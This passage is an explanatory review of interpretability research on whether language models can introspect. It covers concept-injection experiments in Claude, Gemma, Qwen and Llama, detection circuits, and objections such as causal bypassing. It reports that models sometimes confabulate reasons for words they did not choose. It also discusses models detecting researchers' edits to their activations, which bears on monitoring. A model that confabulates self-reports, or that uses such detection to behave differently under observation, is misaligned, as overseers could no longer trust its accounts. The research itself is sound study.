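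In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the learned features consistently scored higher than the alternatives, even on randomly chosen pieces of text. The alternatives were other ways of dividing up a trained network's activations, so this result supports the method but does not answer the objection about random networks. A better reply is that trained and random networks can have similar average scores but different features. A trained network may have features for abstract subjects where a random one has features only for particular words. Heap and colleagues call the scores useful but insufficient, and recommend that researchers measure how abstract the features are and routinely compare them with those of random networks.

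The editing result in the table shows that even a successful edit needs to be compared with edits to random features. The Othello edits are more convincing because the rules of the game specify exactly which moves should become legal, and the network's errors fell by about 95%. If researchers edit a feature they have labelled "honesty" in a chatbot, no rules specify which answers it should then give, so they depend much more on the comparison with random features.

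## Introspection: do models' reports track their internal states?

When people ask a chatbot how it solved a problem or whether it is sure, it usually replies in the first person, as if it had looked inward. *Introspection* is the ability to observe and report one's own states. Such a reply is evidence of introspection only if a model without that ability would probably have replied differently. Researchers can test what a chatbot says about itself by editing the network's internal state.

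The gaming problem applies to introspection too. A model can often give a plausible report of its thinking without introspecting, because people constantly describe their thoughts in the text that models learn from. A model that is asked how it added two numbers may describe the method children learn at school, because people explain sums that way, even if its own network did something else. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites research going back to 1977 in which people also made up plausible explanations of their own behaviour.

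### Four criteria

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria that a model's report must meet to show introspection. The first is *accuracy*, meaning the description must be correct. Reports often fail even this criterion, for example by describing knowledge the model lacks.

The second criterion is *grounding*. The description must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" only because its developers trained it to. The description is then accurate but ungrounded, since the model would give the same description if its architecture were different.

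*Internality* requires the state to influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written. If researchers make a model obsessed with bread, it may infer the obsession from the first few sentences it writes, but any other reader could do the same.

The last criterion, *metacognitive representation*, requires the model to register that it is in the state before it says so. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it is likely to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model need not have recognised anything about itself. Lindsey does not claim to have shown directly that any model meets this criterion. For indirect evidence, he asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because a tendency to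 say "love" does not by itself answer a yes-or-no question.

### Concept injection

To test for grounding, researchers need to know what state the model is in. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, solved this by putting the state there himself, in a procedure called *concept injection*. He first recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words:

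bread vector = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

He then added a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer while the model answered a different prompt. In that prompt, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model said it had detected a thought, named the right concept, reported the detection before mentioning the concept, and wrote coherently. Another Claude model judged the answers. Requiring the report to come first is meant to ensure that it is based on the model's internal state, since a model that has not yet mentioned an injected concept, such as bread, cannot infer the injection from its own words.

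Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials. The injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one. This rules out a false-alarm rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, so on a cautious estimate, a report of an injection was about seven times as likely with an injection as without one. A denial is much weaker evidence that there was no injection, because the models missed most injections.

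The 20% is the rate at the best layer and strength, so it is probably a little too high, like the rating of the best of several Arena variants. The rate also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey just asked whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

Some failures show that a concept can affect a model's words without the model reporting it. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", Claude denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections made it lose track of the question or write nonsense. Successful answers often included details that nobody can check, such as the claim that the thought felt "overly intense". Lindsey counts only the detection and the name of the concept as verified.

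In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into Claude's activations before that word, Claude more often claimed the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting the bread vector after the word, did not have this effect. Claude was therefore using something about its earlier state to judge what it had intended. But the experiment also shows that a report can be based on an internal state and still be false, because Claude had not chosen the word.

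### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while Claude answered unrelated questions to which it normally says no. Claude did not say yes more often.

Other models may behave differently. Victor Godet found that injection pushed Mistral-22B towards "yes" about as much on questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3 as on the question about injected thoughts. Macar, Yang and colleagues describe this result in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), but add that Godet later found above-chance detection in a task without a yes-or-no answer.

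Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a stricter task of this kind. The model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers either inject a concept at one of them or do nothing, leaving the text unchanged in both cases. The model has to name the label where the concept was injected, or answer "none" if there was no injection. The researchers score only the first piece of text it would produce, so the answer cannot draw on anything the model has already written. The table shows averages over six ways of labelling the words.

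| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. A general push towards "yes" could make a model name a position, but would not help it pick the right one. Random vectors of the same size did not produce this result, so the models were not just responding to the size of the change. Writing the concept's name into the text at that position did not produce it either.

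These scores overstate how well the models would do with an arbitrary concept, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located most accurately in earlier trials. Another problem is that when the digits were shuffled, LLaMA reported an injection in 87% of the trials that had none.

### Causal bypassing

Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett raise an objection they call *causal bypassing*. An intervention may change a model's internal state and also cause the model to report that state correctly, without the report depending on the state. In an experiment that Singh and colleagues describe, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between products such as refrigerators using random weights for five attributes. The model's reports of how much it cared about each attribute correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. This result is open to the objection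 because the training could have changed the choices and separately taught the model a fact about its preferences, which it could then recall without examining how it chose.

In concept injection, the model's naming of the concept is most open to the objection of causal bypassing, since a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely. But the concept of bread does not suggest that somebody has tampered with a network. For this reason, according to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett consider detection of the injection the strongest existing test against causal bypassing.

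Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested a less direct route from injection to report. They fixed the text of the first part of a conversation in advance and injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed that part. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether it had detected a thought. The injection could then influence the answer only through the activations the model had stored from the earlier text.

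The model almost always said no, with or without an injection. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the summary of Lindsey's paper.

| Prompt | Probability of "yes" without an injection | Probability of "yes" after an injection |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Document on introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% |

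With the document, "yes" was about 50 times as likely after an injection as without one. If the document had only made the model more likely to claim introspection, the probability of "yes" should have risen by similar amounts with and without an injection. Meaningless filler text of the same length had little effect with this form of the question. The injection hardly changed the model's responses to factual questions with clear answers, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. It had a larger effect on questions that often confuse models, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and raised the probability of "yes" on these by up to 26 points. Some of the effect may therefore come from general uncertainty.

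Results also differed between models. Llama-3.3-70B was right 75% of the time without the document and 38% of the time with it, compared with 50% for guessing. Qwen did about as well when the researchers wrongly told it that they had retrained its weights, so it did not seem to know how they had changed it.

This design rules out two simple explanations for a correct answer, because the model could not infer the injection from its own words and the vector was no longer present to influence the answer directly. But traces of the concept remained in the stored activations, and these could have changed the answer without the model recognising them as unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this and claim only that the model can report an intervention, not that it monitors its own states.

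### Tracing the report through the network

Two studies investigated how an injected concept leads to a report. In the March 2026 study, Macar, Lindsey and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma3-27B and 500 concepts. They found features in the later layers, which they called *gates*, that normally push the model to answer "no". Many features in the layers just after the injection respond to it and suppress the gates, so the model can answer "yes".

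To test this, they returned the gates to their normal levels during an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' levels from an injected run into a run without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25% of the time. The gates therefore partly cause the reports.

The researchers also tested whether detection depends on a single "yes" direction in the activations. If it did, adding a vector might trigger detection, but adding its opposite should not. In 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts they tried, the difference between the two concepts' vectors triggered detection whether it was added or subtracted, which a single "yes" direction cannot explain.

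In a September study, Zou and colleagues point out that these features come from a separately trained approximation of the model, which may not match what the model itself does. They worked with the model's own attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. In each of their three models, a group of 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported an injection, and one or two later heads affected which position it named.

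The researchers combined outputs from different runs to separate the two roles. The middle heads' outputs came from a run with the injection at one position, such as 3, and the later heads' outputs came from a run with it at another, such as 7. The models named the position from the later heads' run in 38 to 40% of trials and the one from the middle heads' run in only 3 to 5%. When the middle heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the models mostly stopped naming positions, even though the later heads' outputs still carried the location.

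This is good evidence that the reports are grounded, because the injected state affects them through identifiable parts of the network. It also makes the simplest kind of causal bypassing, a direct push towards the right answer, less plausible. It does not show that the model represents the injected concept as a state of its own, since even a smoke alarm has a traceable path from smoke to sound without representing its own states.

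### Detecting a change without identifying it

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated concept injection in open models and found that the models could often detect that something was wrong but not say what. Singh and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that the models tended to guess common words. Lederman and Mahowald also suggest that an injection can make the ordinary text the model is reading seem unlikely, which would alert the model to a problem without giving it access to the concept. According to Macar and colleagues, their evidence is that this explains only some of the detections.

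Macar and colleagues' own results also separate detection from identification. At one injection strength, Gemma detected 10.8% of injections but both detected and identified only 4.6%, so in more than half of its detections it named the wrong concept or none. Detection worked best when the concept was injected in the middle layers, whereas identification improved towards the last layers. Returning the gates to normal reduced detection by about three-quarters. But when the researchers made the model start its answer as though it had detected a thought, it still named the concept 46% of the time, compared with 58% before.

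Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that information about an injected concept is sometimes present in the model even when the model does not report it. They gave Qwen a shuffled list of nine concepts, asked which one they had injected, and read its preferences from the layers just before the last. With the document on introspection, these preferences carried 1.05 bits of information, where each bit halves the number of equally likely options. This is equivalent to narrowing nine options to about four. In their best condition, the preferences carried 1.66 bits, equivalent to about three options. The model identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

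Lederman and Mahowald object that such readings show only that the concept persists in the network, not that the model recognises it. The objection is strong because identification was most accurate under a prompt with which the model detected injections no better than chance. It applies less to Lindsey's success rate, since Claude had to report detecting an injection and name the concept in the same answer.

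### Injected concepts and odd prompts

In their "reality check", published in May 2026, Singh and colleagues accept that models can detect injections and ask what the models are detecting. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. *Privileged access* means that nobody could work out the report from the input alone. *Second-order computation* means that the report comes from a representation of the model's own states, much as in Lindsey's fourth criterion.

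Singh and colleagues showed that some earlier experiments had not met the condition of privileged access. In one of these, Li Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the group. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input words did about as well. When they based the groups on an arbitrary pattern of activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always naming the larger group would have.

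Concept injection meets that condition, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But injections also put the model in an unusual state, so a model that reports "something is odd" and one that reports "someone changed my activations" will be right on the same trials. To distinguish these two kinds of report, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed no activations but told the model, in many ways, that it was obsessed with some concept.

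When Gemma-3-27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it never reported an injection in ordinary trials. It reported one in 11% of trials with a real injection and in 49% of trials with the obsessive prompt. Its reports of injection were therefore better evidence of the obsessive prompt than of a real injection.

The researchers then gave models a third option, that somebody had manipulated the prompt. For Llama-3.1-70B, one version of the question gave these results:

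| What the researchers did | Model answered "nothing" | Model answered "injection" | Model answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Added the obsessive prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

After a real injection, the model named the prompt as the cause almost as often as the injection. Its answers were still somewhat informative, since it reported an injection 40% of the time after a real one and 17% of the time after the prompt, a likelihood ratio of 2.3. But the results varied widely between concepts, and Singh and colleagues had picked the layer and strength at which the model detected injections most accurately. With their main wording, the model performed at about chance.

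Singh and colleagues' test may have been harder than Lindsey's in one respect. In the main version, the best place to inject a concept into Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2 of 80, where activations are still close to the input words. Lindsey injected concepts two-thirds of the way through the network, where a change may be easier to tell from a change in the prompt. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on the models Lindsey used because outsiders cannot edit Claude's activations.

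Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection, not an alternative to it. They say a model has introspective access by Lindsey's criteria if its report of an internal change is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words. An obsessive prompt puts a model in an unusual state, so a model that then reports an injection may be right that its state is unusual and wrong only about the cause.

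Singh and colleagues similarly point out that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. Their result is therefore good evidence that these models' reports do not specifically track injections, but weaker evidence that the models have no access to their own states. The result matters most for uses that depend on knowing what caused a state. For example, a developer who wants a model to warn of tampering with its activations could not rely on one that also gives the warning after a strange prompt.

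### A null result and models trained to report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reports that eight open models showed no ability to detect changes to their activations. He altered the activations while the models worked on ordinary benchmark questions, and compared their reports with those from sham trials in which he changed nothing. If the reports contained any information about the changes, detection scores should be higher for the real trial than for the sham in more than half of the pairs. The figure was 50.07% across 11,216 pairs, and a statistical test ruled out all but a tiny advantage over guessing.

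But the networks did contain the information. For two of the models, a linear probe on the activations detected whether Ferrara had intervened, with accuracies of 75% and 96%. Another model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its reported confidence was lower after an intervention.

The largest of Ferrara's models had 15 billion parameters, so size alone does not explain why Zou and colleagues got such different results with models of 4 to 12 billion. The task may explain the difference. Zou and colleagues chose the layer, strength and concepts that worked best for each model and gave it a short list of possible answers, while Ferrara tried many kinds of intervention while the models were doing other tasks. If so, small models have the ability, but only under narrow conditions.

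Training can make detection nearly perfect. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained a model that detected up to 95.5% of injections with no false alarms and identified 71% of concepts it had not seen in training. To check his own method, Ferrara used a model trained this way, and it correctly classified all 100 interventions and all 100 shams.

A model trained to report injections may have learned a new skill during that training. If a linear probe can detect an injection in the activations, training can probably teach the model to detect it too and say "yes". Success on concepts not used in training shows that the model learned something general, but not that it could examine its own states beforehand.

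An improvement is better evidence of an existing ability when it comes from a lighter change. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that they added to Gemma's activations on every trial. Detection on new concepts rose by 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. Because the vector was the same on every trial, it contained no information about whether a concept had been injected, so the model must have got that information from its existing machinery. The layers at which injection worked best also stayed much the same. But the training could still have put general machinery to a new use. This doubt does not apply to the document that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added to the prompt, because it did not change the model's weights.

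Macar and colleagues also removed a direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests. Detection rose from 11% to 64%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. They suggest that developers had trained the model to deny having thoughts, and that this hid some of what it could detect.

The ability does seem to come from the ordinary training that follows learning to predict text. Before that stage, Gemma claimed an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. The researchers also tested versions of OLMo, another model family, from each stage of training. Only the versions trained on pairs of better and worse answers could tell injected trials from untouched ones, and this did not depend on any particular subject in the training data. Detection may therefore be a by-product of training for something else, which would make it less like a deliberately trained skill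 than the detection in Rivera and Africa's models. Researchers do not yet know why training on such pairs produces it.

### Where the parties agree, and a test that could separate them

Most of these researchers accept that injected concepts can affect some models' reports through internal routes, that models miss most injections without special prompting or training, and that detecting a change is easier than naming it. Lindsey, Singh et al., and Pearson-Vogel et al. agree that existing experiments have not directly shown that a model represents its own states as its own. None of the injection experiments tests whether a remark such as "I'm not sure about this" in an ordinary conversation depends on the same mechanisms. The best models Lindsey tested date from 2025, and he found signs that the ability improves as models become more capable.

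They disagree about whether sensitivity to unusual states counts as introspection, which is partly a matter of definition. They also disagree about whether the reports depend on anything more specific than that sensitivity, and an experiment could help settle this.

To test whether a model's reports of injections depend on a general detector of unusual input or on a specific mechanism for detecting internal changes, researchers would need a model that nobody has trained to report injections. They would give it either an injection or a strange prompt that disturbs its activations about as much at the same layers, and ask it which had happened. They would also record the gates that Macar and colleagues found and the attention heads that Zou and colleagues found. If strange prompts and injections affected these parts in the same way and the model could not tell them apart, its reports would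 depend on the general detector. If the parts responded only to injections, and altering them changed the model's answers, its reports would depend on the specific mechanism.

Even the second result would not satisfy Singh and colleagues, because a simple rule could also print "my activations have changed" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold. They would want the model to use the same information for other purposes, such as giving a more cautious answer when its processing has gone wrong. Researchers could test this by switching off the suspected monitor during an injection. If the monitor informs the model about its own processing, the reports and the added caution should both disappear, but the injected concept should still influence what the model writes about.
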